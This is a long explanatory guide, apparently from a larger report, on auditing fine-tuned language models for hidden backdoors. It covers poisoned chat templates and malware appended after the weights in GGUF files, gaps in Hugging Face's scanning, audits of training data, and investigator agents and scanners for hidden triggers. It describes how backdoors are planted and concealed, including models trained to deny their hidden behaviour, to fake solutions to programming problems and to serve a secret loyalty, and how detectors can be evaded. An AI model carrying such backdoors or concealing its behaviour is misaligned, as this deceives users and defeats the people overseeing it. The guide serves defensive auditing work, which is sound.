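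Most differences between a copy's template and the original have harmless explanations. Some repackagers correct mistakes, as genevaquant says it did with its copy of Hermes 4, and others adapt the template to particular software. Companies add standing instructions or safety rules. Fogel and colleagues wrote a protective template that, combined with a safety-minded system prompt, raised models' refusal rate for malicious requests by an average of 12.5%, with no refusals on a set of harmless questions. A test that only checks whether templates match would flag that template just as it would flag a backdoor. Fogel and colleagues conclude that such a test would raise too many false alarms to be practical across a whole hub.

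In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson, of the software company Splunk, reports scanning the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and finding no malicious ones. After he removed duplicates, about 50 templates were worth a closer look. Some differed from the template shown on the model's page, but only in style or structure, usually because the publisher was targeting different software.

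Judging by those numbers, the false alarms also seem manageable if people read the flagged templates. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates among all the GGUF files on Hugging Face in April. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks, and then read only new ones. An auditor checking a single model needs to read only one list of differences.

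They would have to keep reading, though, because Hodgkinson's clean result was from January. By late November, Düzgün's scan had found the five poisoned templates. The scan covered 572,184 templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

An auditor can also replace the template without determining whether it is poisoned. Some software lets the user supply a reviewed template in place of the one in the file, which ThreatRoundup recommends for teams. This removes a poisoned template completely, but the replacement must match the model, since a mismatch can itself weaken the model's refusals.

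### Bytes after the last weight

Mir2k's two models carried extra data after the last table of weights. The index in a GGUF file gives the start and length of each table, so anyone can calculate where the last one ends. Loading software never reads past that point, so a model with data added there works normally and triggers no warning. Safetensors files don't have this weakness, because the loader rejects any file that its tables don't fill exactly.

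Mir2k had added an 11.47-megabyte Windows program that could steal passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. One of the two models had 9 billion parameters, which take up about 4.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight, so the program would add only about 0.25% to the file size. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on either file. An auditor can find the addition by calculating where the weights end and subtracting that position from the file size. A few leftover bytes may be padding, but there is no good reason for megabytes. This check works however well the attacker has disguised the program, because the auditor doesn't need to recognise it.

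An auditor needs this step as well as the template check because a template can be changed after the model is uploaded. Mir2k created its repositories on 22 November and uploaded both models with the hidden program but with clean templates. On 26 November it replaced the templates, after which the command at the start of every answer would extract and run the program. Before that date, an auditor who read only the templates would have passed both models, but one who also checked the file sizes would have rejected them. Anyone whose software fetched the update automatically would have received the poisoned template, which is a reason to pin the version after an audit.

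Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads, 1,946 of Mir2k's models and 482 of timdedid's. People who downloaded from Mir2k before 26 November have the hidden program but not the instruction that starts it.

A size check misses malware written into the weights, a technique researchers demonstrated in 2021. In the lab, Düzgün also hid data in two other places within the GGUF format. His free tool, gguf-radar, inspects the template and the unused space without running anything, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. Hidden data does nothing until a person or another program extracts it, but its presence shows that somebody has tampered with the file.

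### Loading the model in isolation

The auditor should open the model only after inspecting its files, on a machine that holds no passwords or customer data and can't reach other systems. They record which programs start, which files change and which network connections the machine attempts. This can catch code that the auditor misread or didn't notice.

The JFrog model sent stolen data to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face, so a firewall that allowed all traffic to the site would have let the data out. Cutting the machine off from the network completely is safer, but code that has to download its malware will then fail. The fake Privacy Filter's script hid such failures, so nothing would have looked wrong on the screen. An auditor therefore needs to look for attempted connections.

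Seeing nothing suspicious when a model loads is only weak evidence that its files are safe. HiddenLayer found that the Privacy Filter malware checked for common analysis tools and for signs that it was on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts often use. One later version of the malware in the Qwen2 campaign could escape from a container, a lighter form of isolation used on many servers, and take over the machine underneath. Using a spare physical computer that the auditor can wipe afterwards is less convenient but helps with both problems.

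Loading a model also doesn't activate a poisoned template. While the model is open, the auditor can have the software print the full text that the template produces for a few sample conversations. Mir2k's added instruction would have appeared in every printout, while Timdedid's would have appeared only if a sample included the trigger.

### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face automatically checks uploads. In July 2026 its *Hub documentation* listed scans for malware, unsafe pickle files and "secrets" such as passwords left in files by mistake, as well as scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. The malware scan uses the antivirus program ClamAV, according to Dan's *O platformă pentru AI, folosită pentru distribuirea a mii de programe malițioase* (2026). Since October 2025 the file pages have also shown results from VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware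 (VirusTotal, 2025).

These scans have to distinguish harmful code from harmless code. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that code inside weight files isn't always malicious, so JFrog's scanner examines what the code does to reduce false alarms. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face marks some harmless models as dangerous and fails to mark some malicious ones.

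The second kind of error turned up repeatedly in 2026. When investigators discovered the fake Qwen2 model in March, every scan of it had either found no issue or was still queued. Antipov reports that in Pluto's case, the Protect AI and JFrog scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and missed what the Python code did. Hugging Face gave no warning about the model without weights that JFrog investigated.

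None of the listed scans covers chat templates. To test this, Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned GGUF models, which they later removed. Their published evidence is a screenshot of one, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, with a completed scan and no warnings. They told Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out. The lack of alerts on Mir2k's files in November suggests that Hugging Face still wasn't inspecting templates then. For now, a clean scan on a model's page is some evidence against known malware and unsafe pickles, but not against a poisoned template. To check the template, the auditor has to run a tool from outside the hub.

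Hugging Face often acts quickly once someone reports a model. The fake Privacy Filter was still online when HiddenLayer first published its warning on the afternoon of 7 May, and an update early the next morning confirmed its removal. Hugging Face disabled the repositories in the JFrog case on the day they appeared. It has more trouble stopping attackers who return. After Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, deleted the first accounts in the Qwen2 campaign, 19 new repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main model, but a copy under another account was still available. All five of Düzgün's models were online on 27 November, the day he published.

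Part of the difficulty is the number of malicious uploads, many of which have nothing to do with models. In January attackers used Hugging Face to store thousands of variants of an Android program that stole banking details, making a new one about every 15 minutes. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes 3,501 pages on Hugging Face's app-hosting service that led gamers to password-stealing malware, all created in one day. Hugging Face has since disabled them. JFrog thinks the attackers expected each batch to last no more than a couple of days and had the next one ready.

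## Checking the training data and the fine-tuning job

If the fine-tuner shares the training data, an auditor can read the examples that changed the model's weights, even though the weights themselves are unreadable. The data may contain, in plain text, a trigger that would take 30,000 test prompts to hit by chance.

### What the fine-tuner should hand over

The auditor first needs to identify the exact version of the base model, by a fingerprint of its files or, for a closed model, by the developer's dated version name. This rules out an altered copy as the starting point, though not a backdoor that the original developer planted. It also lets the auditor compare the model before and after training. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, customers can start from a model they have already fine-tuned. In that case, the auditor needs the same records for every earlier job.

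The auditor needs the complete dataset, with a note of where each part came from. If the fine-tuner wrote half the examples and downloaded the rest, the auditor can rule out the first half as a route for outsiders to tamper with the model. Some training methods use more than examples. In reinforcement fine-tuning, which OpenAI's *Model optimization* describes, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The auditor needs the grader too, because one that rewards bad answers could corrupt a model even when the questions are ordinary.

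A dishonest fine-tuner could leave the poisoned examples out of the file, but the training settings make this harder to hide. Suppose the fine-tuner declares 10,000 examples, three passes through the data and 20 examples per training step. Training should then take 1,500 steps. If the log shows 1,650, the extra 150 steps could have been used to train on 1,000 undeclared examples.

The file should also include checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, which show roughly when a behaviour appeared. OpenAI makes one after each pass through the training data but keeps only the last three, so the fine-tuner has to save earlier ones promptly. If the final checkpoint matches the released weights exactly, the auditor can rule out later edits, such as the ten-neuron alteration that left no trace in any training data.

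A detailed log connects the data to the checkpoints. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 scheme called Proof-of-Learning, in which the trainer records the settings and the exact examples behind each checkpoint. A verifier repeats a stretch of the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Hardware differences can change the weights slightly even in an honest rerun, so the verifier has to accept a near match. Researchers, including the scheme's inventors, later found ways to exploit that tolerance. A log is therefore good for catching mistakes and careless fraud, but less reliable against someone who set out to fake one. A log from the company that ran the job is stronger evidence than one from the fine-tuner.

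### Why filtering the examples isn't enough

Running every example through a filter for harmful content, the obvious way to check a dataset, can miss an attack and flag ordinary examples instead. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) planted ten examples from a known attack among 990 from an ordinary dataset of helpful answers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 11% of the ordinary dataset, including a reflection on death, and none of the planted examples. It flagged nothing in most of their other attack datasets.

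The tool checks one example at a time, but a model also learns from what the examples have in common. A model trained on many harmless requests that are all obeyed without question can learn to obey harmful requests too. Similarly, the 90 harmless facts together led a model to adopt Hitler's persona.

The examples may also be in a code that the filter can't decode but the model learns during training. In subliminal learning, the examples are lists of numbers written by a misbehaving model. A second model of the same design can pick up the misbehaviour by training on them, although a person reading the numbers would find nothing objectionable. The auditor therefore has to work out what the whole dataset might teach, and then test the model for it.

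### An AI agent that audits the job

Egler and colleagues gave this work to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with no special training. The agent receives the dataset and access to both the original and fine-tuned models. It reads individual examples and can request a summary of the whole dataset, which a cheaper model compiles by reading every example in batches of 100.

The agent uses the data to form a theory of what the training was for. It then asks both models the same questions and compares their answers. It can also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, or a version tailored to its theory, such as one that adds a suspected trigger to each request. Finally, it writes an explanation and assigns a risk score from 0 to 10.

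In one audit, some of the training data was in cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from three examples, wrote a dangerous question in it and sent it to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The original model replied that the message looked scrambled. The fine-tuned model replied in the same cipher, and when the agent decoded the reply, it found a harmful answer. If the agent had tested only in plain English, the fine-tuned model would have seemed safe.

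The team tested the agent on 13 fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models. The eight harmful ones were:

- two that had learned to comply with harmful requests under a particular system prompt
- two that had learned to communicate in code, one of them hidden in ordinary-looking verse
- one trained on insecure code, and another that wrote insecure code only after a trigger
- one trained on number lists from a misbehaving model
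- the one with ten planted examples among 990 ordinary ones

The five harmless ones had trained on general instructions, helpful answers, protein and disease data, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. When it had every tool and a score of 9 or 10 counted as an alarm, it caught harmful fine-tunes in 56.2% of their audits (about 90 of 160). It raised a false alarm in one in 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes. The table compares this with smaller sets of tools at the same false-alarm rate.

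| What the agent could use | Harmful fine-tunes caught |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and standard test | 35.6% |
| Training data, questions and tailored test | 47.7% |
| Training data, questions, tailored test and summary | 4.2% |
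| All of these, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The data was most useful when the agent also had a test it could adapt to what it had read. The tools that caught 4.2% caught 59.5% when the team allowed 5% false alarms. With only 100 audits of harmless models, one or two high scores can move the threshold and greatly change the result. The 56.2% is just as fragile, since it falls to 6.2% if the agent may raise no false alarms.

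Repeating the audit seems to help. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits using only the data and questions, then had another agent review them and investigate further. This caught 49.4% with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. Each of these audits cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average, so a fine-tuning company could afford to run several.

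### Misses and false alarms

The agent caught every attack at least once, but it had the most trouble with the number lists. When it caught the model trained on them, often the wording of the prompts had made it suspect a different attack. It had more trouble with the code hidden in verse than with the simple cipher. It did well on the backdoored model, perhaps because Sonnet 4's training data described similar experiments, but the trigger was a conspicuous piece of text, and Egler and colleagues expect that the agent could miss a trigger that depends on meaning. They also warn that an attacker could write training examples to mislead the agent, though their own attempts to distract it failed.

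Some of the false alarms had a reasonable basis. The Kashmiri model occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently, and the agent flagged the protein model as possibly giving out false medical information. An auditor checking a model for the public should report such behavior even if nobody intended it, though intent may matter to a company deciding whether to ban a customer.

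False alarms matter more to a company that screens thousands of jobs than to someone auditing a single model. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, among 100,000 jobs the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. The auditor can use a lower threshold, because a false alarm only means some extra reading.

The auditing agent also treats the base model as safe and sends only one question at a time. It would probably miss a fine-tuned agent that behaves well for several turns before doing something harmful, unless the training data revealed it. The study didn't test slanted advice.

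### What fine-tuning companies screen for

A company that sells fine-tuning already has the data, both versions of the model and the log, so it could run an audit like this on every job. The published checks are simpler. OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including violence, hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. None of the 13 specifically covers insecure code, bias towards a company's products or an agent that acts without permission. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests as well.

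OpenAI also seems to screen uploads. Thread titles from 2025 on the OpenAI Developer Community forum mention "unsafe" training files, including one that OpenAI rejected after it passed the public moderation tool. Even so, Egler and colleagues produced all eight of their harmful models through OpenAI's service that year.

OpenAI is now closing the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have been unable to start jobs since July. Nobody will be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

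In March 2025, Microsoft's documentation described checks before and after fine-tuning, though the details may have changed since. Microsoft checked the training data automatically, and the job failed if harmful content exceeded a set severity. It then tested the finished model for harmful answers before the customer could deploy it.

Thinking Machines Lab, where Schulman worked when the auditing study came out, promises less. It opened its Tinker fine-tuning service to everyone in December 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) reported. The company's *Service Terms of Use* allow it to monitor how customers use its services and what they upload, but don't require it to. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) confirms that these terms apply to Tinker. The company may screen more than it promises, but someone using the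 finished model can't count on that. A fine-tuner who trains on their own machines faces no outside screening.

### Checking that a paid job was done

The fine-tuner may also need to check that the company did the training it was paid for. A dishonest company could return the base model unchanged, or train on only a fraction of the data to save computing time. Zhang and colleagues' method, vTune, detects this with a harmless backdoor.

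The customer uses a language model to invent two phrases that suit the dataset's subject. They copy some of their own examples, add the first phrase to the questions and the second to the answers, and mix the copies into the dataset, keeping them below 1% of it. After fine-tuning, the customer asks the model roughly ten questions that contain the first phrase. If the model was trained on the dataset, it will usually begin its answers with the second phrase.

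The pass mark can be low because a model that hasn't been trained on the phrase is very unlikely to produce it. Suppose a company that skipped the training had a one in a billion chance of guessing the phrase. If the customer plants 50 examples and requires five matches, vTune's formula, which treats the matches as independent, puts the chance of passing by luck at about 2 × 10⁻³⁹. Zhang and colleagues report similarly tiny figures. These figures overstate the certainty, because all the planted examples share one phrase and a single lucky guess would match every time. The chance of passing by luck is therefore about one in a billion, which is still lower than the test needs.

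In tests on seven datasets with small Gemma and Llama models, most of the trained models produced the phrase over 90% of the time. The lowest rate, from a Llama model trained on Japanese news summaries, was 36%, still well above the 10% pass mark. Zhang and colleagues also paid OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models produced the phrase every time, so OpenAI had evidently trained them on the data.

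Passing this test doesn't prove that the company trained for the promised number of epochs or used the promised method. For example, a customer who paid for full fine-tuning might get a LoRA adapter, though Microsoft says it uses LoRA. Passing also doesn't prove that the company used all the data. In one experiment, five planted examples were enough to teach the phrase in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If the customer plants 50, a company that trains on a random tenth of the data will still use about five, which may be enough to pass.

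More importantly for an auditor, a company that did the fine-tuning properly but also added its own backdoor would pass vTune's test. vTune also leaves a backdoor in the model, which the fine-tuner should declare so that an auditor doesn't mistake it for tampering.

Newer methods are designed to prove how the whole fine-tuning job was done. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes that the trainer commit to a dataset and then produce a zero-knowledge proof that the released model came from a public base model through the declared training on that dataset. Others can check this proof without seeing the private data behind it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how a customer can verify the base model, data, settings and number of steps behind a checkpoint, and later confirm that the company's answers come from that checkpoint.

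The amount of computation required has been the main obstacle to zero-knowledge proofs of training. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 15 minutes per training step for a model with about 10 million parameters, and Hermes 4 14B is 1,400 times that size. Even a proof that required little computation would still be valid for a model trained on poisoned data, so somebody would still have to audit the dataset.

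### Why the check has to come before release

Usually only the fine-tuner and the company that ran the job have everything this check requires. The hub, the repackager and the host receive the weights without the data, and even a published dataset may be incomplete. With closed models, the base model can also become unavailable. OpenAI set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on which one of Egler and colleagues' harmful models is based. After that date, outsiders can no longer compare the harmful model with its base.

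The fine-tuner should therefore arrange the audit before release and keep the records afterwards. A hospital that trained a model on discharge letters can't publish them, but it can let an auditor read them on its premises, and it can then publish the findings with a fingerprint of the dataset. Whether the law requires anyone to hand over the data is a separate question.

Anyone who receives the weights without the training data has much less evidence for finding hidden behaviour. When the agent in Egler and colleagues' tests had no access to that data, it caught at most 19.4% of the harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false-alarm rate.

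## Testing the finished model for hidden behaviour

An auditor who can't see the training data can still test the finished model. The simplest tests need only an account with the service that hosts the model, while the most demanding need the weights of both the fine-tuned model and its base. The simplest tests come first because they catch the most obvious faults, such as a model that no longer refuses anything, and because odd results show where to look more closely.

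### Safety tests and the base model

In a standard safety test, the auditor sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. The auditor should test the exact file that users will get, with that file's template and settings and, if possible, the app's own system prompt. They should ask each question several times, because every answer is partly random, and add everyday questions unrelated to the fine-tuning.

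Tests like these often miss behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. The larger SilentCall agents, for example, had normal-looking benchmark scores. An auditor can repeat the tests under different conditions, and setting the system date several years ahead could have exposed those agents. If the model will use tools, the auditor can connect dummy tools and read the log of what the model does.

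Auditors can't test every possible trigger because there are far too many combinations. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a trigger can be a combination of subjects, a tool's description, the text of a retrieved document, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation.

Next, the auditor asks the base model the same questions, so they don't have to decide what a normal answer looks like. This is especially useful for detecting slanted advice. Suppose the base model recommends a certain painkiller in 50% of its answers to a set of matched questions, and the fine-tuned model does so in 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs about 390 answers from each model. For a difference of two percentage points, they need about 9,800 from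 each.

This comparison can't reveal a backdoor that the base model already had. It also picks up every change the fine-tuner intended, such as Hermes 4's reduced refusals, and an auditor has to set those aside before looking for others. Checking a repackaged copy is easier because the auditor can compare it with the fine-tuner's own release, and the two should behave alike apart from small effects of compression.

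### What an investigator agent can find

Both methods depend on the auditor thinking of the right question. One alternative is to have an AI agent write its own questions and follow up on strange answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works by building 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours.

Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. One group of models favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

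Each behaviour comes in four versions. The team taught it to half of the models through example conversations and to the other half through invented documents describing the model as behaving that way. At first the models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to admit it, using a milder method for some and a stronger one for others.

The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write system prompts and hold conversations, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

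Three of the tools prompt the model in unusual ways. In text completion, the agent removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. In user sampling, the agent has the model write the user's next message instead of an answer. In prefilling, the agent writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The team tried each tool in two forms. In the basic form, the agent wrote every prompt itself, while in the assisted form, a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts and the tool returned all the results.

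| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the three, basic form | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

User sampling is an assisted tool that can find behaviour that conversation misses. With chat alone, the agent rarely noticed the models that praised Anthropic's researchers, because it had no reason to pose as one. When the tool made these models write the user's side of the conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different AI companies. It found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on models with the milder concealment training.

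The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models taught from documents and given the milder concealment training, but in only 22.2% on models taught from conversations and given the stronger kind. On the latter models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 lowered the agent's success rate. An attacker can choose how to train a model, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate of how often the agent would succeed against deliberate concealment.

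These percentages also don't measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a clean model, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour and the agent was instructed to find it. With ten guesses per run, an auditor would have at least nine wrong leads to rule out even after a success. The auditor can test each lead against the base model, which is much easier than coming up with it. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, so auditors can try out their own procedure on them before relying on it.

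Although these three tools count as black-box, they need more control over the prompt than some hosts allow. If a host always applies its own chat template, a customer can't use text completion or user sampling.

More time with the model may not help when the hidden behaviour serves one person or organisation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits detected nothing until the auditor knew whom the model served, and little even then. They did find poisoned examples by reviewing the training data.

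### Why access to the model's internals helped less

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. An auditor with the weights can record these and look for signs of information that doesn't appear in the model's output. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent five such white-box tools. One, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the activations down into features that people can label, such as "government regulation". Another, an activation oracle, is a model trained to describe activations in words.

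These tools helped most on the easiest models, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. For example, in models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with the sparse autoencoder and in 14 with the activation oracle. But it found the bias in 15 runs with assisted prefilling and in 15 with assisted text completion. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with the white-box tools than with chat alone.

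The agent struggled partly because it couldn't turn a clue into the right theory. For example, one set of models faked solutions to impossible programming problems. The sparse autoencoder gave a good hint by pointing to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on false leads.

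The agent also made poor use of the basic prompting tools, never using text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The assisted tools did the repetitive work for the agent, which probably explains much of their lead over the white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of tool design to matter less as agents improve. Their result is therefore better evidence of what a small model could do with these tools than of how much information the activations contain.

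### Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers

A scanner that follows a fixed procedure avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on an agent's judgement. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the four-step scanner that Microsoft announced in February. The scanner doesn't need the training data, a clean copy of the model or any prior knowledge of the trigger.

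In the first step, the scanner draws out text the model has memorised. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model writes both a message and an answer. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from the data that created the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings to get varied text.

In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs and keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping fragments and takes the largest group as its source of possible triggers.

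In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three things. One is attention, which shows how much each part of the text influences the processing of the other parts. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the question that follows it, so the question's words pay it little attention. The scanner also measures how predictable the answer becomes, using entropy:

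H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, H is 3 bits, and if one token is certain, H is 0. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes H towards zero. The last measurement is how unlikely the model's normal answer has become. The scanner adds the three measurements using fixed weights and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.

The fourth step tests those ten on more questions. If any of the ten changes the model's answers by more than a set amount, the scanner flags the model. The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

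Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed reply and on 13 clean models. It flagged 36 of the backdoored models (88%) and none of the clean ones. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the team had used several methods to fine-tune them. The scanner did best on a small Phi-4 model, catching all 12 versions, and worst on a small Qwen model, catching four of six. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger either wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't make the top ten.

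All 41 models had the same backdoor with the same trigger, so the 88% detection rate shows that the scanner can work on different models and training methods, but not that it can find 88% of other backdoors. Even if the results were independent, a sample of 41 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 75% to 95%.

The team also tested six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. These models needed a different final test, which used a program that checks code for known vulnerabilities. The scanner can search for a trigger without information about its effect, but confirming one requires a way to measure the resulting behaviour. Nobody has yet shown a version of the scanner that measures slanted advice.

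Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences. It might miss SilentCall, for instance, because the trigger is a range of dates rather than a fixed phrase. An attacker who edits the weights directly, as in the ten-neuron attack, leaves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise, so the scanner's first step would find nothing.

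### Comparing the model's activity with a clean reference

Sampling text from some models may reveal little, even when an attacker trained them on poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai trained a Qwen model to respond with a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They reported that only one of 512 text samples from this model was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of one of the books.

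This is evidence against relying on memorised text alone, but it isn't a fair test of Microsoft's scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues drew short samples at a single setting, whereas the scanner varies the settings and looks for repeated strings. They also tried only one backdoor, and its trigger was an attitude that users could express in many ways, so there was no fixed string to find.

One method compares the suspect model with a clean one. The auditor fine-tunes a trusted public model until its activations match the suspect's on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never include the trigger, so this reference model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a much wider range of subjects and ranks the subjects by how much the two models' activations differ.

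For the Harry Potter model, the general subject of Harry Potter ranked first out of 518, although ordinary questions about the books didn't set off the backdoor. For another model, which turned inappropriately romantic when users were in distress, the top subjects included the death of a parent and a serious diagnosis in the family. An auditor who saw either list would know what to ask about next. The ranking didn't require the models to write any answers, so it could also expose a behaviour that someone reading the answers would overlook.

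Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, and all of them had activations far outside the normal range on prompts containing the real trigger. An auditor won't have those prompts, so finding the trigger depends on related subjects standing out too. If the trigger is a meaningless string of characters, no subject is related to it. In two such models, whose triggers removed all refusals, the prompts that stood out most were mostly requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks. That suggested someone had tampered with the models' refusals but gave no clue to the string.

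The method was less successful at finding political censorship in two unmodified Chinese models. It ranked politically sensitive Chinese subjects first for one model but outside the top ten for the other. It also worked much less well when the reference model came from a different family. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers had deliberately included a few subjects close to the triggers, so the method might do worse with a general list of subjects.

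Every model, including a clean one, will have some subject at the top of its list, so the auditor has to treat the results as leads and follow them up with questions. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest having an AI agent ask these questions but haven't tested the method with an agent.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

All of these methods run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to find the trigger without running it. The auditor subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights to isolate the changes made by fine-tuning. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular word, some of those changes should have an unusually strong effect on that word.

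The method measures this effect for every token the model knows, about 50,000 in the main tests. The raw measurements are nearly useless, because fine-tuning any given base model tends to have a strong effect on the same tokens. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes, their measurements had a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore also needs about five clean fine-tunes of the same base, and calculates a score for each token:

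z = (effect in the suspect model − average effect in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

If a token's effect is 9 in the suspect model, and clean models average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, its score is 4. The method calculates scores at several places in the early layers, takes each token's highest, and reports the token with the highest score overall. In three cases where Khilar tried both the scores and the raw measurements, the scores found part of the trigger every time, while the raw measurements never did.

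Khilar fixed the method before testing it on new triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the token the method reported was part of the real trigger. An auditor who has one word of a trigger can guess the rest and see how the model reacts.

The results are impressive, but they come from one independent researcher, who published them in November 2026. Nobody else appears to have repeated them. The 14 models used six triggers, and all had the same hidden behaviour of agreeing with a user's wrong answer. All of them had fewer than 0.5 billion parameters, so Hermes 4 70B is at least 140 times larger. Khilar cites another weights-only detector that was perfect on models with 1.5 billion parameters but not much better than chance at 7 billion.

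Khilar also found two ways to defeat the method. When the attacker knew which layers the method reads, it found the trigger in none of 16 models, and half of those backdoors still worked perfectly. When the attacker knew its formula, it failed on both triggers tested, and the backdoor again remained fully intact. Khilar then used the scores to judge whether a model had a backdoor at all, which wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a different speed from the reference models. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both errors.

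An auditor of a downloaded model may also struggle to get the exact base model and several clean fine-tunes of it, all of which the method requires. They may have to make the fine-tunes themselves. If they have only a compressed GGUF file, its rounding errors will be mixed in with the changes from fine-tuning, and Khilar didn't test whether the trigger would still show.

### Why most alarms would be false

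A hub that scanned every upload would have the same trouble with false alarms as a company that screens fine-tuning jobs. Suppose it holds 100,000 fine-tuned models and 10 have a backdoor. A scanner that detects 88% of backdoored models would flag about nine of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 100 flagged models would have a backdoor.

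The balance changes if the auditor already has reason to suspect the model, such as a publisher using a false name or a poisoned template in the same folder. The table uses the same scanner throughout.

| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | If the scanner flags the model | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 82,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 1 in 820 |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 1 in 75 |

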